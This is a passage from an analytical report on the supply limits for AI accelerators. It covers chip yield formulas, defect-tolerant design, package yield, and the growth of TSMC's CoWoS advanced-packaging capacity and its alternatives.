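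Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it estimated had more than $15 billion of computing in mid-2025, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer waits, which accumulate from one step to the next, to delay this until around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5 times a year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI's main estimate is a delay of about a year for each tenfold increase, but it also discusses a case in which the delay is four months "instead of 8 months". It points out that companies can sometimes cut lead times drastically, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. That example is less useful for wafers, because hiring more builders can speed up a data centre but not the supply of EUV mirrors.

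Growth since mid-2025 shows little sign of slowing. In the year to late 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose to 2.1 times its earlier level, close to the 2.2 times that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI before any delay. This is only weak evidence against the argument that delays will slow growth, because Nvidia's revenue reflects sales across the industry rather than one company's stock of computing. Epoch AI's projection also allows for fast growth in the first year or two, since the delays accumulate over time.

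The assumption that investors wait for returns from one project before starting the next looks weaker, because TSMC is building several 3nm fabs at once and chipmakers are trying to reserve lithography machines for 2029 and 2030. If a foundry starts a two-year project every year, it gets new capacity every year once the first is finished, and each project can be larger than the last. The two-year wait delays the new capacity but doesn't slow its growth. Growth slows when the wait gets longer, or when nobody will start a project until the previous one has paid off.

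Waits for some equipment seem to be getting longer, as Epoch AI expected. AI companies have kept growing partly by using existing but finite reserves, including machines that used to make 5nm chips and wafers that would have gone to phones. Accelerators used about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. If their demand for wafers doubled every year while foundries increased supply by 30% a year, their share would reach half in less than four years. After that, taking every remaining wafer from phones and PCs would only double the number available for accelerators.

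## Yield: how many chips on a wafer work

A foundry that cannot supply more wafers can still supply more accelerators if more of the dies on each wafer work. An entrant that raises its yield from 45% to 60% gets a third more working chips from the same wafers. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so the entrant also pays for the dies that fail.

Random defects come from particles and small process errors in unpredictable places. For example, a speck of dust may join two wires. Systematic defects recur because something in the design or the process causes them. A certain arrangement of wires may print badly wherever it occurs, or the dies near the edge of every wafer may have films that are too thin. Engineers can remove a systematic defect once they find its cause. Random defects never quite disappear, and a larger die is more likely to have one.

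Die yield is the share of dies without systematic defects multiplied by the share without random defects. The standard formulas cover only random defects.

### From defect density to yield

Engineers measure random defects by the defect density, D0, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. At a D0 of 0.1, a die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of one Blackwell die, has 0.8 defects on average. Some dies have two or three defects and many have none, so fewer than 80% of them fail.

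To find the share with none, imagine the die as 800 squares of one square millimetre. Each square has a 0.1% chance of containing a defect. If the defects fall independently of one another, the chance that all 800 squares are clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 800 times, which is about 45%. With n smaller squares, the chance is (1 − A × D0 ÷ n)ⁿ, where A is the area of the die in square centimetres. As n grows, this approaches the Poisson formula:

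Y = exp(−A × D0)

For the 8 square centimetre die it gives exp(−0.8), or 44.9%.

Real wafers usually yield more working chips than the Poisson formula predicts, because defects cluster. Five defects on the same die ruin only that die, instead of the five they would ruin if each landed on a different one. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* (Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan) credits Murphy with finding in 1964 that the formula was far too pessimistic for large chips.

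Suppose half of a wafer has 0.2 defects per die and the other half has 1.4, so the average is still 0.8. The first half yields 82% and the second 25%, so the whole wafer yields 53%, compared with 45% if the same defects were spread evenly.

Murphy's answer was to let the expected number of defects vary from die to die and to average the Poisson yield over all the possible values. Murphy used a triangular distribution, which runs from zero to twice the average and peaks in the middle. The result is:

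Y = ((1 − exp(−A × D0)) ÷ (A × D0))²

This gives 47% for the same die. Later researchers replaced the triangle with a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose spread is adjustable, and obtained the negative binomial formula:

Y = (1 + A × D0 ÷ α)^(−α)

Here α is the clustering parameter, and a smaller α means stronger clustering. The yield is 49% with α = 3 and 56% with α = 1. As α becomes very large, the formula approaches Poisson's. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of 0.3 to 7. The negative binomial fits real wafers better because engineers can match it to both the average number of defects and how unevenly they fall. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses it in its cost model and describes it as one of the most widely used yield formulas.

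The three formulas differ by only four percentage points here, but the gap widens as defects become more common. At a D0 of 0.5, the Poisson yield of the same die is 2% and the negative binomial yield is 8%.

### What a good die costs

Epoch AI estimates the price of a 4nm wafer at about $18,500. The table uses that price and the negative binomial yield to calculate the number of good dies per wafer and the cost of each.

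| Die and defect density | Dies on a wafer | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial (α = 3) | Good dies | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm², D0 = 0.1 | 62 | 45% | 47% | 49% | 31 | $610 |
| 8 cm², D0 = 0.05 | 62 | 67% | 68% | 69% | 43 | $430 |
| 4 cm², D0 = 0.1 | 137 | 67% | 68% | 69% | 94 | $200 |

Halving the defect density cuts the cost of a good die by 28%. Halving the die area raises yield by the same amount, because yield depends only on defect density multiplied by die area. Smaller dies also waste less of the wafer at its round edge. Two good half-size dies together cost about $390, 35% less than one full-size die.

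A defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre is realistic for a mature process. According to Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, TSMC's 5nm process had a density of 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, and TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 within months. The 7nm process had reached 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. Cutress suggests that EUV lithography helped the 5nm process by removing steps that could each have added defects.

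Cutress also calls any D0 below 0.5 generally good. At a D0 of 0.5, a phone processor of about one square centimetre would yield 63%, while an accelerator die eight times as large would yield 8%. Accelerator designers therefore need a much cleaner process or a design that can work despite defects.

### Designing chips that survive defects

Accelerators are well suited to repair because most of the chip is copies of the same core. A designer can build more cores than the product needs, test them all and switch off the bad ones. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 cores, and the finished product uses 132 of them, according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025).

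Suppose the cores fill half of an 8 square centimetre die and only they have spares. A defect in a core uses up one spare, so only a defect in the other 4 square centimetres ruins the die, and the Poisson yield rises from 45% to 67%. If the designer also adds spare rows to the on-chip memory and spare links between blocks, leaving only 2 square centimetres unprotected, the yield reaches 82%. This helps explain why Epoch AI's most likely yield for a Blackwell die, 60%, is higher than the formulas give for a die with no spares.

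In the first version, the designer gives up 8% of the cores on each die and gets about 50% more usable dies from each wafer. Twelve spares are far more than random defects alone would require, since the average die has fewer than one defect. Nvidia probably also uses them to replace working cores that are slow or draw too much power, and to save dies on which a cluster of defects has hit several cores.

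A company can also sell dies with more faults as a cheaper model. In 2006 Intel sold its two-core Core Duo with one core disabled as the Core Solo, and AMD and Intel still sell processors this way. If half of the failed dies in the table's first row were good enough for a cheaper model, saleable dies per wafer would rise from about 31 to 46 and their average cost would fall from $610 to $400. This works best for a company with many kinds of customer. An entrant with one product and a few large buyers may do better to set its specification low enough for most dies to meet it, as Nvidia did with the H100.

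Splitting a design into smaller dies, often called chiplets, saves money only if the manufacturer tests the dies before joining them. If each half-size die has a Poisson yield of exp(−0.4), the probability that two untested dies are both good is exp(−0.8), the same as the yield of one full-size die. Testing lets the manufacturer discard a bad die and still use the good ones.

The halves also need circuits to communicate with each other. If these add 10% to the area of each die, a good pair costs about $450 instead of $390, so the saving over one large die falls from 35% to 25%. Joining the dies also adds packaging work. Nvidia's Blackwell doesn't get this saving because each of its two dies is already close to the reticle limit.

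### A chip the size of a wafer

Cerebras' current processor, the WSE-3, is a single square of silicon of 46,225 square millimetres, more than 50 times the area of an H100 die. At a D0 of 0.1, it would have about 46 defects on average. Under the Poisson model, the chance of a defect-free chip is about one in 100 billion billion, so the design has to work with defects in it.

Cerebras does this with very small cores. Each takes up about 0.05 square millimetres, roughly 1% of the area of an H100 core, so a defect disables very little of the chip. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which the product uses 900,000. When testing finds a defective core, Cerebras uses extra links between the cores to route data around it, and a nearby core takes over its work. Programmers don't have to know where the faults are.

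The wiring between cores also has to cross the scribe lines, the narrow gaps where a saw would normally cut a wafer into dies. Cerebras worked with TSMC for more than two years on a way to print links across them. The first version of its chip had 400,000 cores and used only 1.5% of its area for spare cores and links, and every wafer from TSMC was reportedly usable (AIwire (2019)).

Cerebras calculates that 59 defects would disable 361 square millimetres of silicon on a wafer of 72 H100-sized dies, while 46 defects would disable 2.2 square millimetres of its WSE-3, a 164-fold difference. Small cores help because each defect disables less silicon, but the 164-fold figure overstates the commercial advantage, because 361 square millimetres is only 0.6% of the GPUs' total area. Cerebras and Nvidia also switch off far more cores than defects require, leaving about 93% of the WSE-3's cores and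 about 92% of the H100's active.

Cerebras acknowledges that memory, controllers and wiring may take up as much as half of a GPU, and that defects can cluster in one area in greater numbers than its spares can replace. One formula is therefore not enough to estimate the yield of chips with spares. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) combines the negative binomial formula, applied to the area of individual cores, with Monte Carlo simulation of whole chiplets.

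### How yields multiply

A package works only if every part works and the assembly succeeds, so small failure rates compound. If a package contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and each of the ten has a 99% chance of being good, all ten are good 90% of the time. An assembly yield of 98% then reduces the share of working packages to 89%. The same compounding occurs inside each HBM stack.

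The effect is much worse with untested processor dies. At a die yield of 60%, both dies are good in only 36% of pairs, and the package yield falls to 33%. Each failed package also wastes eight stacks of memory.

For a package like the Blackwell B200, testing the dies before packaging cuts the cost of each working package from about $14,000 to about $5,700, not counting the test itself. The memory costs about $2,900 at the price Epoch AI uses, and packaging costs about $1,100. Two untested dies cost $600, which brings the total to $4,600 per package, but only a third of those packages work. Two dies that have passed a test cost about $1,000, which brings the total to $5,000, and 89% of those packages work.

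This is why the manufacturer tests dies before packaging them. The industry calls the ones that pass "known good dies", although no test finds every fault. Engineers measure a test by its coverage, the share of possible faults it can detect. A common approximation for the share of bad dies among those that pass is:

1 − Y^(1 − T)

Y is the die yield and T is the test coverage. At a yield of 60% and coverage of 98%, about 1% of the dies that pass are bad, which matches the 99% used above. At 90% coverage, about 5% are bad, so the package yield falls from 89% to 82% and each good package costs roughly $400 more.

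*Chiplet Actuary* also treats single-die and multi-die chips differently. The overall yield of a single-die chip is the product of its wafer, die, packaging and testing yields. For a chip built from several dies, multiplying the yields gives the wrong cost, because the manufacturer discards some parts early, when they are cheap, and others late, along with everything attached to them.

### What an entrant inherits and what it has to fix

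An entrant that uses a mature TSMC process benefits from the low defect density that TSMC achieved while making chips for others. A particle in a lithography machine is as likely to ruin an entrant's die as one of Nvidia's, and TSMC's engineers have already traced and removed many sources of particles. Engineers find more faults in a process as they use it to make more chips and a wider variety of designs. When TSMC compared its recent processes in April 2025, it named high volume and product variety as the main drivers of falling defect density (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*).

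TSMC also has recent experience making large dies. SemiWiki reports that TSMC expected shipments of dies over 500 square millimetres to rise sixfold between 2022 and 2026. An entrant that moves to a new process early gives up part of this advantage. At a D0 of 0.2, the 8 square centimetre die would yield 28%, compared with 49% at 0.1.

An entrant still has to fix faults in its own design, which can be serious, as they were with Nvidia's Blackwell. TSMC had been making chips in the 5nm family for about four years when Nvidia found that Blackwell's yield was too low. The samples worked, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had changed a mask without changing what the chip does (Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia expects billions Blackwell sales Q4 after fix*). Huang later said the cause was a design flaw that was entirely Nvidia's fault. Seven types of chip, all designed from scratch,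 had to go into production at the same time (HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*).

Nvidia did not explain the flaw in detail. Epoch AI treats it as a packaging problem and says the mask change had resolved it by late 2024. Either way, TSMC's low defect density could not have prevented it.

TechPowerUp (2024) reported that Nvidia also sold chips from the low-yielding batches to meet demand, which reduced its gross margin. Nvidia could afford this because it charges many times what its accelerators cost to make. An entrant that had promised its first customer a low price could lose money on every chip during the months before a new mask showed results.

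Dies also vary in speed and power because transistors on different parts of a wafer are never quite identical. Some dies run slower than intended or use more power at the same speed, so a die can pass every logic test and still miss its specification. This variation matters more in large systems, because accelerators that train a model together often have to wait for the slowest one. Designers leave margins for it, which reduces performance, and include spare cores so that the worst cores on each die can be disabled.

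Samsung's 2nm process shows that solving the defect problem doesn't solve variation between chips. With its yield near 60%, Samsung moved engineers to work on power and heat, trying to keep the differences between chips small enough for customers. Some overseas tests had found that its first 2nm phone processor used more power than Qualcomm's latest chip for the same tasks, according to Bao's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*. An entrant has to measure this variation for its own chip, because it depends on the circuit layout as well as the process.

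Test coverage also depends on the design. Engineers have to build test circuits into the chip before tape-out and write the programs that detect faults. If they leave part of the chip hard to test, neither TSMC nor a testing company can do much about it afterwards.

### How far to trust reported yields

Foundries rarely publish yields for current processes. At its 2025 symposium, TSMC presented data showing a lower defect density for 2nm than for 3nm, 5nm and 7nm at the same stage of development, but Tom's Hardware's report gives no absolute figures. In April 2026, TSMC said 2nm yield was improving faster than 3nm yield had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

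The yield percentages in the press mostly come from analysts and unnamed people in the industry. After Intel's results for the second quarter of 2026, John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, estimated yields of 90% for TSMC's 2nm process, 85% for Intel's competing 18A and 50% to 60% for Samsung's 2nm (LaPedus, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*). A quarter earlier, he had estimated Intel's at 65%. Intel said only that 18A yields were ahead of its expectations. In October 2025 it had described them as usable but not yet commercially comfortable, and didn't expect them to reach the industry's normal level until 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind*). Intel may have improved quickly, but one analyst's estimate is weak evidence for a 20-point rise in three months.

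Several reports put Samsung's yield between 50% and 60%. Bao, citing the Korean outlet ChosunBiz, says it rose from 30% in mid-2025 to the 50s in January 2026 and almost 60% in September. The agreement between reports is somewhat reassuring, although they may rely on the same sources.

Even an accurate yield percentage means little without the die size. The first products on these processes are mostly phone and laptop processors, which are far smaller than accelerators. The table assumes that the reported yields are for dies of one square centimetre and uses the negative binomial formula with α = 3 to estimate the yield of an 8 square centimetre die with no spare cores.

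| Process | Reported yield | Implied D0 | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 2nm | 90% | 0.11 | 47% |
| Intel 18A | 85% | 0.17 | 33% |
| Samsung 2nm | 60% | 0.56 | 7% |

TSMC's yield appears to be 1.5 times Samsung's on a small die and almost seven times Samsung's on a large one. The last column probably understates Samsung's yield, because some of its failures are likely systematic and don't necessarily increase with area. Spare cores would also raise all three figures. An accelerator designer would still have a much harder time on Samsung's process than the reported 60% suggests.

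Test chips can mislead in the other direction. VectorShift's *2026 Q2 summary* of TSMC's results lists a yield of about 90% for a 256-megabit memory test chip on A14, the generation planned after 2nm. Such chips are small and consist mostly of one repeated pattern, so the figure is a poor guide to the yield of a large processor. Foundries normally share defect densities with prospective customers in confidence, so an entrant has better numbers than the press, but it learns the yield of its own design only when the first wafers come back.

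## Advanced packaging

After a die passes its tests, it must be packaged with memory and given a way to connect to a circuit board. TSMC does both for most accelerators with its CoWoS packaging. In 2025, four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity but only a tenth of the world's advanced logic wafers. TSMC has been expanding CoWoS faster than any other part of its business, and capacity is on course to grow roughly eightfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026.

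### From blank wafer to finished package

CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) is named for its order of assembly. Chips go onto a wafer, and pieces of that wafer then go onto a substrate. SemiAnalysis describes the steps for CoWoS-S, the version with a silicon interposer.

To make an interposer, TSMC etches deep, narrow holes into a blank silicon wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will later carry power and signals down through the interposer, but at first they stop partway through the wafer. TSMC lays several levels of copper wiring over them to connect the chips to one another, then adds tiny copper pillars capped with solder. The interposer has no transistors, but making it still takes much of the equipment of a chip factory. Contract packagers such as ASE and Amkor therefore have to buy silicon interposers from a foundry such as UMC.

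Bonding machines then pick up processor dies and HBM stacks that have passed testing and set them face down on the pillars. The connections, called microbumps, are about 40 micrometres apart, roughly half the width of a human hair. According to SemiWiki, they must be aligned to within a micrometre. An oven melts the solder and bonds every die on the wafer in one pass.

The joints are fragile, so TSMC fills the gap under the dies with a liquid resin called underfill and bakes it until it hardens. It then encases the dies in more resin and polishes the surface flat. Next, it turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, an eighth of its original thickness, until the copper vias show on the back. TSMC adds larger solder bumps there, saws the wafer into modules and solders each module onto a substrate. It attaches a metal lid or stiffening ring before the final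 tests.

A defective interposer costs little if TSMC finds it before placing any chips, but if an interposer cracks during grinding, the dies and memory on it are lost too.

### Silicon, organic layers and bridges

An interposer for a modern accelerator is several times larger than the reticle limit, so TSMC must print it in several exposures and join the patterns at their edges. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues) describes how TSMC's engineers reached about 2,500 square millimetres by stitching four exposures together. Making the interposer even larger slows the lithography machines, makes the joins harder to align and raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole piece.

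A large silicon interposer is risky because its yield falls with area, as a processor's does. Interposer wiring is coarse, so its defect density might be only 0.02 per square centimetre, a fifth of a typical figure for a mature processor node. At that density, the yield formulas for processors give 61% for a 25 square centimetre interposer and 98% for a piece of one square centimetre.

CoWoS-L takes advantage of this difference by using small silicon bridges only where chips need very dense wiring between them. TSMC makes the bridges, tests them and uses only the good ones. To build the interposer, it plates copper posts onto a temporary carrier wafer, places the bridges among them, fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes everything flat and adds a wiring layer. It attaches the processors and memory afterwards, so a badly placed bridge doesn't waste them. In the test package that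 Hu and colleagues built, more than ten bridges connected three processor dies and eight HBM stacks.

A third version, CoWoS-R, replaces the silicon with flexible layers of polymer and copper. These absorb some of the stress between the chips and the substrate, but their finest wires are 2 micrometres wide, compared with 0.8 in the bridges that Hu and colleagues tested. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives a limit of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, for CoWoS-S and recommends the other two versions for anything larger. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the usual choice for AI chips through 2028, according to I-Connect007.

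### Why bigger packages are harder to make

Designers want larger packages because they hold more processors and memory. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle interposers. It plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks (TSMC, 2026).

Large rectangles leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer. Nvidia gets 16 Blackwell packages from each interposer wafer. The other figures in this table are geometric estimates that allow for a 3-millimetre rim. The last column gives the same calculation for a square panel 310 millimetres across.

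| Interposer | Area | Packages per 300 mm wafer | Packages per 310 mm panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles (about Blackwell's size) | 2,900 mm² | 16 | 25 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,600 mm² | about 10 | about 16 |
| 14 reticles | 11,600 mm² | about 3 | about 6 |

Three 14-reticle interposers cover only half of a wafer. They would carry about 30 processor dies, nearly as many as the 32 on a Blackwell wafer, but 60 HBM stacks instead of 128. So wafers per month is an increasingly poor guide to how many accelerators TSMC can package. To get 500,000 accelerators a year at a packaging yield of 98%, an entrant would need about 2,800 CoWoS wafers a month with 15 packages per wafer, or about 4,250 with ten.

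Warping also gets worse with size. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree, and a typical organic substrate by about 15. When a 100-millimetre package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the silicon shrinks by 0.05 millimetres and the substrate by 0.3. The solder holds the two together, so the package bends. Some bumps lose contact with their pads, while others squash together and short-circuit. For a given curvature, the height of the bend rises with the square of the package's length. Intel displayed a test package 240 millimetres square at an industry conference in 2026, and Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) observed severe warping in it (*EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*).

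### What a 98% yield requires

TSMC said in May 2026 that its 5.5-reticle CoWoS yield had passed 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). By August it was reporting yields of at least 98% for several customers' AI products and 99% for some of them (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*).

A package with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks requires ten placements. If each succeeds with probability p and nothing else can go wrong, the package yield is p¹⁰, so a 98% yield requires p to be about 99.8%, or one failure in 500 placements. The required success rate is higher in practice because grinding, moulding and soldering can also fail, and a 5.5-reticle package probably holds more than ten parts.

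Larger packages hold more parts, so each part must be placed more reliably to keep the same yield. If 99.8% of placements succeed, a 14-reticle package with 30 parts would yield only 94%. To get back to 98%, TSMC would have to cut failures to about one in 1,500 placements.

TSMC has not said exactly which failures it counts in its yield figure, and it has an interest in reporting a high one. The figure is also well above the 65% to 95% that Epoch AI assumed for the Blackwell B200, one of the first products to use CoWoS-L. Both could be right, since yield usually improves with volume, and an entrant's first package may well start closer to Epoch AI's range.

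The same yield loss costs more in packaging than in the fab, because a failed package also wastes the finished dies and memory inside it. A B200-like package contains about $5,000 of dies, memory and packaging work. Each working package costs about $5,100 at a 98% yield and about $5,560 at 90%. For 500,000 accelerators a year, the lower yield adds about $230 million. The entrant would also need about 9% more HBM, which is in short supply.

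### The Blackwell fault of 2024

Nvidia's H100 used a silicon interposer. For Blackwell, Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L, which TSMC first put into volume production in 2024. Before a fault became public, TrendForce predicted that validating the new packaging would take a long time and that Blackwell would not ship in large numbers until the fourth quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025, according to TechPowerUp.

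In August 2024 Nvidia disclosed a low yield for Blackwell, a problem it fixed by changing a mask. Epoch AI treats this as a packaging problem, which is plausible because Blackwell was Nvidia's first accelerator to combine large processor dies with bridges, moulding compound and an organic substrate, all of which expand by different amounts when heated. Working samples had not exposed the problem, since a few good chips are weak evidence of the yield in volume production.

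Production recovered within months, and volume shipments began at about the time TrendForce had forecast. The recovery mattered because DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, expected Nvidia's use of CoWoS-L to rise from 32,000 wafers in 2024 to 380,000 in 2025.

The fault shows the limits of test packages. The one Hu and colleagues built survived 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125 degrees Celsius and passed every standard reliability test. Those results showed that CoWoS-L could work, but not how well a particular product would yield. An entrant that adopts a new packaging method has to learn the yield with its own chip.

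### How TSMC expanded its capacity about eightfold

TSMC doesn't publish its monthly CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and supply-chain reports. The last column gives earlier forecasts for the same dates.

| End of year | Wafers a month | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 14,500–16,600 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 65,000–80,000 |
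| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 88,000 |

The starting capacity is the least certain figure. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities* reported 8,000 wafers a month during 2023, with plans for 11,000 by the end of that year. Wccftech's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report* later gave 15,000. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) implies about 16,000, since it expected a 120% increase to bring capacity to 35,000. The low estimate of 13,000 is halfway between the planned 11,000 and Wccftech's 15,000.

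The estimates in the middle of the series are better supported. IDC (2024) put TSMC's output for the whole of 2024 at 330,000 wafers, or 27,500 a month, which is about the average if monthly capacity rose steadily from 16,000 to 39,000. For 2025, SemiMedia gives 65,000 to 75,000 a month, and Epoch AI's estimate of 66,000 is within that range.

TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers per month, above Epoch AI's 90,000 to 110,000. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) may explain part of the difference, as it reports that TSMC originally planned 110,000 and later passed 130,000.

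According to the reported figures, capacity grew 7.5 to 11 times in three years. The lower end is more likely, because Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in August that capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years, or grown a little under eightfold in total.

TSMC had been producing CoWoS since 2012 and had more than 60 customer designs in production or development by August 2019, so when demand rose sharply in 2023, it could copy lines that already worked. CoWoS capacity was also easier to expand than leading-edge fab capacity, because interposer wiring is dozens of times wider than the finest wiring in a processor and doesn't need EUV machines.

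TSMC also found buildings quickly. TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) credits part of that year's growth to a plant TSMC had bought from the display-panel maker Innolux. By August 2026 TSMC was running ten packaging sites, and DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) cites suppliers as saying that building crews were working around the clock at nearly all of TSMC's new plants.

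Spending on advanced packaging is large, but it is a modest share of TSMC's capital budget. On its July 2026 call, TSMC said that packaging, testing, mask-making and some other items would together take 10% to 20% of that year's capital budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion.

TSMC also ordered machines early. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, compared with 12 to 18 for a leading-edge fab. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) reports that TSMC placed a new round of orders in March 2024 for delivery in the fourth quarter. TrendForce (2024), citing the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ, reports that by October TSMC had told suppliers what it would need in 2026, and that their 2025 schedules were almost full. A newcomer trying to build its own packaging line that autumn would have had to wait behind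 those orders.

The forecasts in the table were mostly too low. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC's capacity to grow by 26% in 2026 and thought shortages fairly unlikely, partly because it expected Nvidia's orders to weaken. Orders grew instead, and TSMC added far more capacity than forecast. Packaging companies can evidently respond to higher demand within about a year if they are willing to pay for the machines.

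### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Equipment suppliers expect TSMC to reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. Eastmoney reports hopes of reaching 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), summarising the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gives 260,000 as the target for 2028. Growth from 130,000 to 200,000 would be 54%, well below the near-doubling of recent years.

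The schedule depends on machines that TSMC had not finished ordering in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that toolmakers were still waiting to learn how TSMC would divide its orders and feared late deliveries. Machines ordered in July would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would still have to install and qualify them. Much of the new capacity would therefore arrive in the second half of 2027.

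Larger packages could absorb the increase in wafer capacity. If every customer moved from 16 packages per wafer to ten, 200,000 wafers a month would produce about two million packages, slightly fewer than 130,000 wafers do at 16. Customers won't all switch at once, and each larger package does more computing, but the number of packages available to an entrant would grow little.

Reports disagree about how soon the shortage will end. In June, investors expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. In July, Wei said that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, but by August TSMC was very close to meeting demand, according to He. In late October, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices, which TSMC had not confirmed. A supplier that expected spare capacity soon would have little reason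 to raise prices so sharply.

### Ways round TSMC's packaging lines

Contract packagers, known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), offer the most direct alternative. In August 2024, DIGITIMES expected ASE and Amkor together to have 17,000 wafers a month of similar capacity by the end of 2025. In June 2026, TrendForce reported that OSATs could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month that year, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000. ASE and its subsidiary SPIL avoid buying large silicon interposers by using organic wiring layers, with embedded silicon bridges where the chips need denser connections, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026). These companies are probably the easiest route for a small entrant, which doesn't need the largest packages. But DIGITIMES estimated that only about 8% of high-end cloud accelerators would use CoWoS-like packaging from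 OSATs in 2025, so OSATs had much less experience than TSMC with large AI packages.

Intel's EMIB replaces the interposer with silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, which saves silicon and avoids fitting rectangular interposers onto a round wafer. In the original version, power for the circuits above a bridge had to come from the side. The newer EMIB-T carries power straight up through copper vias in the bridge, which Intel says cuts voltage loss by 68% to 80%. Ahmad and colleagues call EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators and expect Google to use it for its ninth-generation TPU.

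Intel hopes to reach high volume in time for customers' launches in 2027. Reports in May 2026 put EMIB-T's yield at about 90%, and TrendForce described a significant improvement by August. Ahmad and colleagues still rank EMIB-T behind CoWoS in several respects, including the capacitors that keep the voltage steady, and note that TSMC has years of experience in volume production. Wei welcomed the competition in July because TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers, so it gains if Intel packages chips that TSMC could not have packaged itself.

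AMD's own method, Elevated Fanout Bridge, places the bridge on top of an ordinary substrate. AMD used it for the MI250X accelerator in 2021. According to Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck*, a blog's summary of trade reports, AMD is now expanding the method alongside CoWoS because OSATs can do the assembly on lines that don't make interposers, and it has committed more than $10 billion over three years to suppliers in Taiwan. This gives AMD a second source, but few entrants could afford to invest that much to secure one.

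Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer used as a carrier with a rectangular panel. A panel 310 millimetres square has only 36% more area than a wafer, but the table of package sizes suggests it could hold twice as many 14-reticle packages. TSMC calls its version CoPoS, for chip-on-panel-on-substrate. TrendForce (2026) expects pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, and Nvidia's Feynman is likely to be the first product. TrendForce's *FOPLP Heats Up* (2025) reports that ASE and Powertech are also investing in panels. Warping remains a major obstacle, and most panel packaging in 2024 was for small chips, such as power-management chips. An entrant planning to ramp up production before 2029 can't count on panels.

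Switching to any of these alternatives after tape-out also requires at least some new masks, because the positions and spacing of a processor's bumps depend on the packaging method. The designer then has to qualify the package again.

### Substrates

Most of these alternatives use the same kind of substrate as CoWoS. An accelerator substrate is a stack of fine copper wiring layers separated by an insulating film, usually Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), made by the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. Hu and colleagues built a test package with an interposer of about 2,500 square millimetres on a substrate of about 5,300 square millimetres. As interposers grow, each accelerator uses more substrate, and larger substrates are harder to keep flat.

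Borecraft reports that ABF substrates have sold out at Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB, the three main Taiwanese makers, with orders extending into 2028 and 2029. In August, TSMC's He named memory and ABF substrates as the main bottlenecks in the AI supply chain and expected substrate supply to stay tight for several years. EMIB and AMD's bridges may add to the pressure, because they avoid the interposer by placing greater demands on the substrate. An entrant that moves from CoWoS to one of them could wait longer for substrates than it would have waited for CoWoS capacity.

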